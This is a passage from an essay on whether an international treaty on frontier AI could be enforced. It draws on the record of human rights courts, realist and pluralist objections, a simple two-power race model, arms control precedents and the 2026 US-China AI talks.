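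The studies accounted for selection by controlling for factors such as a country's earlier record, wealth, population, level of democracy and wars, and the second study also compared repressive states with one another. But controls cannot capture a government's private intentions, which could bias the results either way. If sincere governments are more likely to ratify, treaties should look more effective than they are, which makes the lack of a visible effect stronger evidence against them. If abusive governments ratify to improve their image, treaties will look less effective than they are.

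The measurements may also be inaccurate. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors had become stricter, so the same conduct received a worse score in 1999 than in 1976. After he corrected for this, states that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture tended to treat people better, although the uncorrected scores had suggested the opposite. Some of the sceptics' evidence probably reflects better reporting of abuses.

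In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons also tried to separate the effect of treaties from states' existing willingness to respect rights. She used factors such as a country's legal tradition and ratification procedure, which affect whether it joins a treaty but should have little direct effect on how it treats prisoners. She found the clearest benefits in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so, where people had something to gain from a treaty and some freedom to use it in campaigns and lawsuits. People in stable autocracies lacked that freedom, and those in stable democracies usually had less to gain.

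China is a stable autocracy and the United States a long-established democracy, so the two main hosts of frontier AI are both outside the group in which Simmons found treaties most useful. An AI treaty could still add more in the United States than this finding suggests. Stable democracies gained little from a torture treaty partly because they already had laws against torture, but they have no licensing laws for frontier AI.

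### Refusal and exit

The European Court's most conspicuous current failure is the case of Osman Kavala, a businessman who funds civil society groups. Turkish police arrested him in October 2017. In December 2019 the court found that the authorities had detained him to silence him, and said that Turkey must release him immediately. Instead, a Turkish court sentenced him to life in prison in April 2022 for trying to overthrow the government.

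The Committee of Ministers had by then used its strongest legal procedure. By a two-thirds majority, it can ask the court to rule that a state has disobeyed a judgment, and in July 2022 the court ruled that Turkey had. According to the Council of Europe, the committee discussed Kavala at every meeting in 2025 and regretted the lack of concrete progress. It has used the procedure only one other time, against Azerbaijan over the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov. Azerbaijan released him in August 2018, eight months after the referral. In 2025, however, Azerbaijan stopped dealing with the committee and sent it nothing after 18 March, although about 10% of the open cases are against Azerbaijan.

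The committee's only remaining sanctions are to suspend or expel a member. Expelling Turkey would not free Kavala, and it would deny everyone else in the country access to the court.

Expelling a state limits the court's jurisdiction over it. The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the court can hear complaints only about what Russia did up to 16 September that year. Russia is still legally obliged to implement the relevant rulings, according to the Council of Europe's *Widespread progress implementing European Court of Human Rights rulings, but challenges remain* (2026), but it no longer communicates with the committee about them. At the end of 2025, it had 3,025 cases outstanding, nearly 44% of the committee's total, and owed more than €3 billion including interest. The €1.87 billion that the court awarded to shareholders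 of the oil company Yukos in 2014 must account for a large part of that debt.

An AI treaty would face a worse version of the same dilemma, because if its members expelled a country for hiding a training run, they would also lose the right to send inspectors there.

Venezuela withdrew voluntarily from the American Convention on Human Rights. In June 2012 the Inter-American Court ruled that Venezuela had held Raúl Díaz Peña, who was convicted of bombing diplomatic buildings, in inhuman conditions. President Hugo Chávez called the ruling disgraceful and announced that the country would leave. The government gave notice that September, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, as the Convention requires. The court can still hear cases about events before that date.

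African governments have an easier way to avoid challenges, because they can stay in the African Court while blocking suits by individuals and NGOs. Those suits are allowed only if the state has made a separate declaration, which it can later withdraw. Twelve states made one, and Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia have withdrawn theirs. Amnesty International says all five did so because they disagreed with the court's decisions. Côte d'Ivoire withdrew its declaration in April 2020, about a week after the court told it to suspend an arrest warrant for Guillaume Soro, a former prime minister who wanted to run for president.

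These five states are still formally members of the court, but states and the African Commission rarely bring cases. In 20 years, only one state has sued another, and the Commission has referred only three cases, the last in 2013. The court received only six new contentious cases in 2025. Tanzania hosts the court and is the state it has ruled against most often. The judges have repeatedly asked Tanzania to restore access.

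The African Court ruled in 2016 that states may withdraw the declaration that gives individuals and NGOs access to it, but only with a year's notice. Tunisia's withdrawal of March 2025 therefore took effect in March 2026. In allAfrica's *Tunisia's Withdrawal of Individuals' and NGOs' Access to the African Court*, Tunisian and international groups described the withdrawal as part of a wider attack on the rule of law under President Kais Saied. Tardzenyuy argues that the optional clause itself doomed the court's effectiveness from the start. That seems right, because any government that has just lost a case will be tempted to withdraw if doing so leaves the state's membership and reputation largely intact.

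States that stay in the system do not always obey it either. In 2017 the African Court found that Kenya had violated the rights of the Ogiek, an indigenous people it had evicted from the Mau Forest. At a hearing in November 2024, Kenya told the judges that it had not complied and asked for three more months (African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, 2025). In December 2025 the court found that Kenya had still not carried out several orders and issued new ones, according to allAfrica's *African Court On Human and Peoples' Rights Issues New Orders to Kenya*.

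Governments can also get rid of the court. The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, ruled in November 2008 that Zimbabwe's seizure of white-owned farms was racially discriminatory. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling, and Mike Campbell, the farmer who had brought the case, died in 2011 without getting his land back. In 2010 the bloc's leaders suspended the tribunal instead of disciplining Zimbabwe, and they later adopted a new protocol under which only states could sue.

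South African courts agreed to enforce the tribunal's order that Zimbabwe pay the farmers' legal costs, and in 2015 a house that Zimbabwe owned in Cape Town went to auction. A supranational ruling can therefore sometimes be enforced against a state's property abroad, if a national court is willing. Such enforcement can collect a debt, but a South African court could not have restored a farm in Zimbabwe.

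Backlash also comes from democratic governments. Several EU states are now challenging the European Court's case law on migration, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Human Rights celebrates a “very productive” 2025* (2026).

### What money added in Poland

The European Union has a separate court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which can fine member states. The EU also pays its poorer members large sums, so it can collect their fines by deducting them from these payments. Poland tested both powers between 2017 and 2024.

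The first dispute was over logging in Poland's ancient Białowieża Forest. In July 2017 the court ordered Poland to stop logging while the case was pending, but Poland continued. In November the court threatened a fine of at least €100,000 a day. Poland then stopped logging and never had to pay the fine.

The second was about a disciplinary chamber that Poland's government had created, which could punish judges for their rulings. In July 2021 the court ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work. When Poland did not, the court fined it €1 million a day from early November. Poland refused to pay, and the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Poland replaced the chamber with a new body in 2022, and in April 2023 the court halved the daily fine because Poland had partly complied. The fines totalled about €556 million by June 2023, when the court gave its final judgment.

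The same government had obeyed the smaller threat and defied the larger one because logging mattered little to it, while control over judges was central to its programme. A government will pay a fine to keep doing something it wants badly enough.

The EU was also withholding up to €137 billion, an amount the fine of €1 million a day would have taken about 375 years to reach. It had made Poland's share of the pandemic recovery fund depend on judicial reform and had blocked other money as well. The prospect of the recovery money probably explains why the old government replaced the chamber at all. But the Commission released the funds only in February 2024, after Polish voters had elected a new government the previous October. It based that decision largely on the new government's plans.

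Financial pressure therefore made disobedience more expensive and gave the opposition a good argument, but it did not force a determined government to give way. The EU could apply this pressure only because Poland wanted to remain a member and received more from the common budget than it paid in.

### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China, the two main host countries, is subject to a regional human rights court. The United States signed the American Convention in 1977 but has never ratified it or accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights monitors cases against the United States, but it is not a court. Asia has no regional human rights court for China to join. Neither country lets individuals bring complaints against it to any UN treaty body.

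UN committees also review regular reports from both countries under the treaties they have ratified. China has not ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but the Human Rights Committee reviews Hong Kong because Britain had extended the treaty there. In 2022 the committee called for the repeal of Hong Kong's national security law, and the authorities refused.

The conditions that have helped elsewhere are mostly missing too.

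| What has helped | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A court with jurisdiction | None of the regional courts | None |
| National courts that apply its rulings | Independent courts, but they usually need a statute from Congress | Courts answer to the Communist Party |
| Money or benefits the state would lose | Little that any rights body controls | Little that any rights body controls |
| Voters who can replace a defiant government | Yes | No |
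| Groups free to campaign and sue | Yes | Hardly |
| An order that costs the government little | Perhaps for incident reports; not for halting a major run | The same |

In *Avena* (2004), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans facing execution that they could contact their consulate, and it ordered a review of their convictions. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but he also withdrew the country from the agreement that had let Mexico sue, much as the five African governments later closed off a way to sue them in court.

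Texas refused to hold the review for one of the prisoners, José Medellín. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the International Court's ruling without legislation, and that the president could not enforce it by himself. Congress did not pass a law to enforce it. The International Court then issued an interim order against the execution, but Texas executed Medellín three weeks later. In Oklahoma, by contrast, the governor had commuted another prisoner's death sentence in 2004, partly because of the International Court's ruling.

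Under an AI treaty, a president might accept an order to suspend a training run and still lack the legal power to impose it on a company. Congress would have to give such orders domestic legal force in advance, so that a federal judge could enforce them like any other law. This would also rely on the condition the United States meets best, a judiciary that companies and officials normally obey.

The studies give little reason to expect courts or campaigners to make China's government comply. Its compliance would have to depend on reciprocal inspection and on having something valuable to lose by not complying.

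Rights bodies have no money to withhold from either country, but the AI industry depends on foreign suppliers and customers. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that produce them, and Europe is a large market for the finished models. A treaty that reserved some of this trade for members in good standing would give them a reason to stay, as EU funds did for Poland. Such a treaty would probably work better on companies than on governments. The US government already has considerable influence over who may buy the chips and the machines.

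The European Court of Human Rights does have jurisdiction over one important site of frontier AI development, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Someone in Britain could argue before the court that the government must regulate DeepMind's work there. If the claimant won, Britain's record suggests that it would pay any compensation and obey an urgent order about one person, but that a general reform the government disliked could take more than a decade, as it did with prisoners' votes. Google could move its most sensitive work to California long before such a reform took effect.

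## The realist objection: powerful states will not be bound

The states that ignored rights courts had at least accepted them at some point. The United States and China would first have to accept an AI treaty, and political realists expect them to refuse, or to sign and then ignore whatever gets in their way. Realists hold that power and interest, more than law, determine what states do. Their best-known arguments against a world constitution differ. The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that only a people can make a constitution, and that humanity is not a people. The Italian philosopher Danilo Zolo thought that global institutions serve the strongest states. The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner hold that states follow international law when it serves their interests.

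### Schmitt: a constitution needs a people

In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), Schmitt separates a constitution from the clauses written in it. The constitution is a people's decision about the form of its political life, and the clauses are valid only because of that decision. In *The Concept of the Political* he adds that such a people is a group able to tell its friends from its enemies and, if it must, to fight. Humanity has no enemy on this planet, so it cannot be such a group. (An AI system that had escaped human control might come close to supplying one, but that would be a bad time to start drafting.)

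Schmitt applied the argument to the League of Nations. According to Yousef Sandoval, in *Teología política y Naciones Unidas*, he held that a real federation needs homogeneous members and a guarantee. By a guarantee he meant article 10 of the League's Covenant, under which members agreed to protect one another's territory and independence, rather than a guarantee in Ferrajoli's sense. The League had too many members to be homogeneous, and Schmitt saw article 10 as a way to hold Germany to the Treaty of Versailles. He concluded that the League was merely an administrative body that had become a tool of American imperialism, although the United States never joined it.

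Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, and Yousef Sandoval reads his attack on the League as hostility to any legal limit on politics, above all the ban on war. Schmitt's point about guarantees still deserves serious attention. States that promise to protect existing borders must accept those borders as fair, and Germany did not. Similarly, if a treaty froze AI capabilities at today's level, China would have to accept whatever lead American companies had when it signed.

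Ferrajoli's main answer is that no democratic country has the unity Schmitt requires either. And while Schmitt's argument counts against a Constitution of the Earth, it hardly counts against a treaty on frontier AI. Schmitt had no objection to organisations in which sovereign states meet to keep the peace among themselves, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed their declared stockpiles without becoming one people.

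A weaker version of his doubt applies to both. Yousef Sandoval sides with Ferrajoli against Schmitt, but she thinks a worldwide public aware of the need to act is still a long way off. She says the pandemic showed that appeals to reason do not always work, and that a constituent process would also have to move people's feelings. People can want a treaty with China without sharing an identity with the Chinese, but a senator who votes for one needs some voters who care about it.

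### Zolo: global institutions serve the strongest

Zolo's *Cosmopolis* (1995) observes that after each great European or world war, the victors founded an institution to keep the peace and gave themselves control of it: the Holy Alliance in 1815, the League of Nations in 1919 and the United Nations in 1945. He thought the 1991 Gulf War showed where this leads, because the Security Council authorised force against Iraq and the United States then ran the war largely as it wished. On this view, a stronger world authority would be a more useful tool for whoever controlled it. Zolo preferred a looser order, with more regional bodies, more negotiation and minimal common rules.

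Ferrajoli accepts much of this diagnosis. Yousef Sandoval quotes a 2004 book in which Ferrajoli compares the international community to a world government run by the Security Council's five permanent members. His remedy is to abolish the veto, but states that complain of a privilege often want to share it. Yousef Sandoval also cites the Spanish political scientist Carlos Taibo, who found that many reform plans would have given a veto to more countries, such as Germany, Japan, Brazil, India and Nigeria.

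The record since Zolo wrote supports him only in part. In 2000 the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose main backers included NATO countries, declined to investigate NATO's bombing of Serbia. But the Security Council refused to authorise the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Russia's president in 2023 and Israel's prime minister in 2024, so neither body was simply doing what the strongest state wanted. Still, they did not get their way. The United States invaded Iraq anyway. Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when it received him in 2024, and Washington sanctioned the court's prosecutor and several judges in 2025.

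So the main trouble may be that global institutions achieve little against powerful states, rather than that they always serve them. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, whom Yousef Sandoval discusses, describes a related trap in which lawyers need somebody's power to put a legal principle into effect and end up making excuses for that power. An AI inspectorate would need American and Chinese help to enter data centres in those countries, so both governments would have a say in what it looked for.

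### Goldsmith and Posner: law follows interest

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Goldsmith and Posner assume that states act rationally to advance their interests, as their leaders see them, and try to explain international law from that assumption alone. One of their examples is the treatment of enemy coastal fishing boats, which navies at war often left alone. In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the US Supreme Court held that customary law required this. Goldsmith and Posner reviewed the historical record and argued that the supposed rule had not restrained navies, which spared the boats when they had no military reason to take them and seized them when they had one.

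They explain apparent obedience to law by four patterns of behaviour.

| Pattern | Why states act alike | A possible case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence of interest | Each would do the same whatever the others did | Each keeps dangerous models away from terrorists |
| Coordination | Each wants to do what the others do | A common form for reporting incidents |
| Cooperation | Each gives up a gain now because the other would retaliate later | Both hold back from a risky training run |
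| Coercion | A strong state makes a weak one comply | A country that sells chips makes a buyer accept inspectors |

A treaty that stopped the two leading powers from racing would have to rely mostly on cooperation. Goldsmith and Posner think two states can cooperate if they care about the future, can tell when the other has cheated, and expect to keep dealing with each other. They doubt cooperation can hold among many states, because each would leave punishment to the others. It therefore helps that frontier AI has only two main hosts. But retaliation deters only a state that will still be vulnerable to it, and a government that expected AI to give it a permanent lead would have much less to fear.

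A weakness of the theory is that "interest" can be stretched to explain any conduct after the event. Goldsmith and Posner also pay little attention to what happens inside a state after it ratifies a treaty. If Congress turned an AI treaty into a statute, a company that broke it would face an American judge, whatever the president thought the national interest required. Fear of retaliation can hardly explain why European countries changed their laws on gay rights after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against another country.

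### Ferrajoli's two realisms

In his 2024 essay, Ferrajoli divides realism into two kinds. *Vulgar realism* treats the results of political choices as if they were facts of nature, and its motto is that there are no alternatives. He considers this reasoning circular, because scholars describe how governments behave and infer that they could not behave otherwise, and governments then cite the inference to excuse themselves. *Rational realists* start from the same unpleasant facts but design a remedy. He puts Hobbes, Kant and Marx in this second group, together with the more advanced constitutions.

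Ferrajoli's argument is modeled on Hobbes, who pictured people without a state as wolves to one another and concluded that they would all be safer if they gave up private violence under a common power. Ferrajoli says that the wolves are now artificial ones, states and markets, with far more destructive power than any earlier weapon gave anyone, so a rational pact is more urgent than it was in Hobbes's day. In his view, the real utopia is the belief that things can go on for long as they are.

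He writes that nothing justifies optimism about the pact and that short-sighted governments and private interests will probably prevail. But he insists that this makes a world constitution improbable, not impossible, and that people who confuse the two excuse the powerful.

This reply works well against a minister who says that nothing can be done about an AI race, but much less well against the realists themselves. Zolo proposed an alternative. Goldsmith and Posner expect states to behave differently as soon as their incentives change, which is close to what Hobbes thought about people. Ferrajoli can fairly call their view incomplete, but not vulgar.

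Hobbes is also difficult to cite in support of a world government. In *Leviathan* (1651) he observed that kings face one another with weapons drawn, like gladiators, yet he proposed no ruler over them. He thought their rivalry did not make ordinary life miserable, because each king kept his own subjects at work and in order. Zolo made a similar objection to the argument that states need a world government because individuals need a state. Ferrajoli could answer that a nuclear war would now kill the subjects along with the king, and that an AI system nobody could control might do the same. In Hobbes's state of nature even the weakest could kill the strongest, which gave everyone a reason to make peace, and technology is bringing states closer to that condition.

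But Hobbes also held that agreements are only words unless there is force to back them. Ferrajoli wants to abolish national armies and leave the use of force to the police, and the states with the largest armies would have to give theirs up first.

### If three powers had to agree first

In a 2025 interview, Ferrajoli called the political obstacles enormous but not insuperable. He said that if the United States, Russia and China decided to end the risk of mutual extermination, all the other states would join them. He was talking about disarmament, but an AI treaty would depend at least as much on the consent of the great powers, though Russia's would matter less.

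The remark is a large concession to the realists, because it makes the founding of the whole system depend on what three governments see as their interest, roughly as Goldsmith and Posner would predict. Zolo would see a new Holy Alliance in a world order founded by the three strongest military powers. Ferrajoli's draft guards against that by denying them a veto or a permanent seat on the Security Council, but those are the terms most likely to keep them out. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft UN Charter to show smaller countries that voting down the veto would destroy the Charter, and they gave in.

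It is also doubtful that every other country would join. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and nearly every country eventually joined. But India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea left the treaty and built them too. A few such exceptions might be tolerable in an AI treaty if the countries outside it had few advanced chips, but could be fatal to it if they had many.

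The distinction between the improbable and the impossible is sound, but a diplomat with limited time also needs to know how improbable agreement is. If each of the three powers had a one-in-five chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would agree would be 0.8%. But their decisions are not independent, because each would be more willing to sign if the others did. The chance might be close to zero while all three wait, and quite high once two have agreed. Ferrajoli's best defence is probably that the odds depend partly on what the powers expect of one another, and people can change those expectations.

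### A model with two powers

A simple model shows when expectations matter and when only penalties will do. Two powers must each decide whether to race, meaning to train more powerful AI faster than is safe. Racing brings a power a gain of *A*. It also raises the probability of a shared catastrophe by *p*, and the catastrophe would cost that power *L*. The other side detects racing with probability *d* and then imposes a penalty of *S*. Restraint pays when

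*pL* + *dS* ≥ *A*

Let *A* be 10 and *L* be 1,000. These numbers are only illustrations.

| Added risk *p* | Expected loss *pL* | What sanctions *dS* must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 0 |

At 0.5%, the risk of catastrophe offsets half of what a power hopes to gain from a violation, and sanctions must offset the other 5. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of 10 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be 50, five times the hoped-for gain. If they catch half of all violations but also accuse an innocent power 10% of the time, complying becomes less attractive and the penalty must rise from 10 to 12.5.

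At 2%, racing gains a power 10 at an expected loss of 20, so it would hold back without being threatened. It may still need a treaty, because the gain from racing probably depends on what its rival does. A power that holds back while its rival races falls behind and may fear for its security. Suppose racing is worth 30 in that case. With the same expected loss of 20, each power does better to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races.

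Game theorists call this an assurance problem. If *q* is the probability that the rival is racing, the expected gain from racing is 10 + 20*q*, and restraint is at least as good a choice as long as *q* is no more than 50%. Each power needs only enough evidence to think that the other is more likely than not to be holding back, and inspectors could provide it even if nobody were strong enough to punish a violation.

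The model leaves out several complications. Nobody knows *p*, so each government acts on its own estimate. If Washington believed 2% and Beijing 0.5%, or the other way round, one would need reassurance and the other deterrence, and the same treaty would have to provide both. Leaders may also discount a disaster that would come after they leave office. Several companies are racing inside each country, and the government may not fully control them. The model also omits who imposes *S*. With two powers, only the rival can, and it usually hurts itself too when it cuts off trade or starts racing again.

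The calculation also counts losses only to the power that makes the decision. The United States and China have about 1.75 billion people between them, so it leaves out more than six billion others who would share the catastrophe. A rights theorist would object to this omission more than to any of the numbers.

Knowing more about a rival's capabilities can make an AI race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger grew when there were more teams, and also when the teams knew more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. An inspectorate should therefore tell each power whether the other has kept to the limits, but as little as possible about how good the other's models are.

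### What rivals have signed, and kept

The nuclear ban treaty is the realists' favourite example. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to make, hold or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. For most of the countries that joined, *A* was close to zero, because they had no nuclear weapons and no plans to build any.

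Supporters reply that a ban can stigmatise a weapon even among states that reject it, and landmines provide some evidence for this. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, but it almost entirely stopped laying them. In 2025, however, after their security had worsened, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Stigma seems to work best on states that don't badly need the weapon, and governments may come to think they badly need frontier AI.

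Rivals have kept other agreements that restricted them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and none of them has done so since. They had also wanted to ban underground tests, but the Americans asked for about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered three. So they banned the tests that each could detect from outside and left underground tests for later.

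By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union could accept much more than they had before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk to check what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. These inspections are a counterexample to the claim that a great power would never let foreigners watch its most sensitive industry. Under New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia both met a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads by 2018.

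The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. In the model's terms, *d* was low, and the Soviet leaders apparently believed that *A* was high. A ban on dangerous training runs without inspection would invite the same behaviour, and hidden training may be as hard to find as a hidden laboratory.

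None of these agreements relied on a court that could overrule the parties, and each party could leave after a few months' notice. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. These agreements are good evidence against the crude realist view that great powers accept no limits. They are also fairly good evidence for Goldsmith and Posner, because the limits lasted about as long as both sides wanted them. Ferrajoli wants a guarantee that holds after one side has changed its mind, and arms control between rivals offers no example of that.

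### What AI company staff asked for

Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter on 28 July 2026. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Without calling for a pause, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, so that the option exists.

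They also describe their situation much as a game theorist would, writing that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge is useful in an assurance problem because each side has to know that the other would hold back, and that the other knows the same about it.

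The signatories of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so they know the technology and have money at stake in it. But signing a letter is easy, and someone who intended to race would also want rivals to believe in restraint. The letter supports the view that many insiders would slow down if others did, but it does not show that their companies would. It also provides no evidence about the Chinese government, whose agreement the proposed tools would need.

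### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). A White House fact sheet did announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet next by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. It was not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what either side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

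China published a matching account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which briefly lists the same dialogue and channel. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's English report uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference, though trivial, is a bad sign for early agreement on how to define a dangerous model. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

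The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on one substantive point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

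Even a spoken promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to what its foreign minister had told a Danish diplomat about Greenland in conversation. But the judges in that case knew what he had promised. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. It is unclear, for example, whether an officer who approved a hundred targets in a minute would count as involved. Until such questions are answered, nobody can show that either side has kept or broken the agreement. The understanding also covers only the military use of AI, but a company's training run could go wrong without any military involvement.

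The September texts do not limit what either country may build, let one inspect the other, or set penalties, so *d* and *S* in the model do not change. The dialogue and the channel could still affect *q*, each side's estimate of whether the other is racing, and could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack. The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the test ban that August. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

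## The pluralist objection: no single legal order should have the last word

Realists doubt that powerful states would obey a global constitution, but legal pluralists would object to one even if every state obeyed it. They hold that several legal orders already govern the same people, including national, EU, trade and human rights law, and that none should have final authority over the others. When two orders conflict, pluralists want the courts and governments involved to argue and adjust their positions, without a supreme court to decide for them.

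### Why leave the last word open?

Pluralism grew largely out of a dispute between courts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1970 that European law prevails even over national constitutions. In 1993 the German Constitutional Court held that it would check whether EU institutions were staying within the powers Germany had given them. Each court was right by its own rules, and the Scottish philosopher Neil MacCormick concluded that law could not settle the matter, because any rule about who has the last word belongs to one of the two systems and binds only people who already accept that system. He later retreated, arguing that international law obliges both sides to resolve their conflicts. The legal theorist Neil Walker thinks nobody can rank the rival claims, since there is no neutral standpoint.

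MacCormick and Walker were mostly describing Europe. Krisch (2022) argues in *The case for pluralism in postnational law* that open contest between legal orders is also a good way to organise law beyond the state. In his version, the orders share no constitution, and the courts of each decide when to defer to another. This differs from federalism, where levels of government disagree inside one constitution.

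One of Krisch's reasons is that constitutions preserve the arrangements of the society in which they were written. The US Constitution, for example, gives every state two senators. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, and today it has about 67 times as many, but the rule is almost impossible to change. Krisch expects a world constitution to go out of date even faster, because institutions beyond the state change more quickly. Ferrajoli's draft is especially vulnerable to this objection because it has no amendment procedure.

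Krisch also suspects that the powerful write constitutions to suit themselves. He cites Ran Hirschl, who studied Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa and found that elites entrenched rights partly to protect their own position from voters. A global constitution drafted now would probably preserve the advantages of today's great powers, as the UN Charter did with the veto. Where no legal order is supreme, weaker groups have more places to resist, although they may win in one and lose in another. Campaigners against a dam on India's Narmada river turned the World Bank against the project, and the Bank's funding ended in 1993, but India's Supreme Court let construction continue in 2000.

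Krisch's remaining argument borrows from the separation of powers. A national government answers to its voters but may harm foreigners, while a global body can consider everyone but is remote from them all. Neither has a full claim to obedience, so each should be able to challenge the other. The deference a body deserves depends partly on whom it includes. Krisch would give little deference to the Financial Action Task Force, a small group whose rules on money laundering affect nearly every country. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would have the same defect.

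Krisch concedes that flexible arrangements work best among people of goodwill, and that rigid rules may be better when goodwill is short. Goodwill was short in Poland in October 2021, when the Constitutional Tribunal, by then full of the ruling party's appointees, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. At the time, the government was defying the order to suspend its disciplinary chamber for judges. The tribunal's reasoning resembled the German court's in 1993, but the ruling served a government that was trying to control its judges.

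### Whose values become universal?

The Canadian philosopher James Tully objects to the content of constitutions as well as to their rank. In *Strange Multiplicity* (1995), he argues that modern constitutions require indigenous peoples and other minorities to fit uniform institutions of European origin, and present that uniformity as neutral. He proposes treating a constitution as a continuing negotiation in which peoples keep their own customs unless they agree to change them.

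Scholars in the Third World Approaches to International Law movement make a similar complaint about the law between states. The legal historian Antony Anghie, for example, argues that European jurists developed the doctrine of sovereignty partly to explain why colonised peoples did not have it. These scholars doubt that rules written mainly by powerful states become universal just because everyone must obey them.

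Any treaty on frontier AI would face this suspicion. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the nuclear non-proliferation system "nuclear apartheid", because it let five states keep weapons it denied to the rest. A licensing system that only the existing American and Chinese developers could satisfy would invite the same charge. The charge would be fair if the rules only protected those companies' lead, but much less so if they also stopped the companies from training models that nobody could make safe.

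### The Kadi case

German judges had already shown how one court can change another legal order without having authority over it. The company that lost in Luxembourg in 1970 took its dispute back to Germany, where the Constitutional Court held in 1974 that it would review European law against German rights so long as (*solange*) Europe had no adequate catalogue of its own. The company lost again, but European judges then developed their protection of rights, apparently in response to the ruling. In 1986 the German court said it would refrain from such review so long as European protection remained broadly equivalent to Germany's, though it never conceded that the Court of Justice was supreme.

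Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, made a similar argument against the United Nations. On 17 October 2001 the Security Council's sanctions committee listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets to carry out the Council's resolutions. Nobody gave him reasons or evidence. Under the UN Charter, duties to the Security Council override a state's other treaty obligations, and in 2005 the EU's lower court held that it could test the freeze only against the few norms that no treaty may override.

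Kadi appealed, arguing that European courts must review such measures so long as UN law offered no adequate protection, according to the judgment on the legal database BAILII. Miguel Poiares Maduro, the court's adviser in the case and a theorist of pluralism, suggested that European judges might have stood aside if the UN had had an independent tribunal.

On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, holding that no international agreement can prejudice the EU's constitutional principles. The judges said they were reviewing only a European measure and were not disputing the UN resolution's primacy in international law. But a member state could still owe the UN an asset freeze that EU law forbade.

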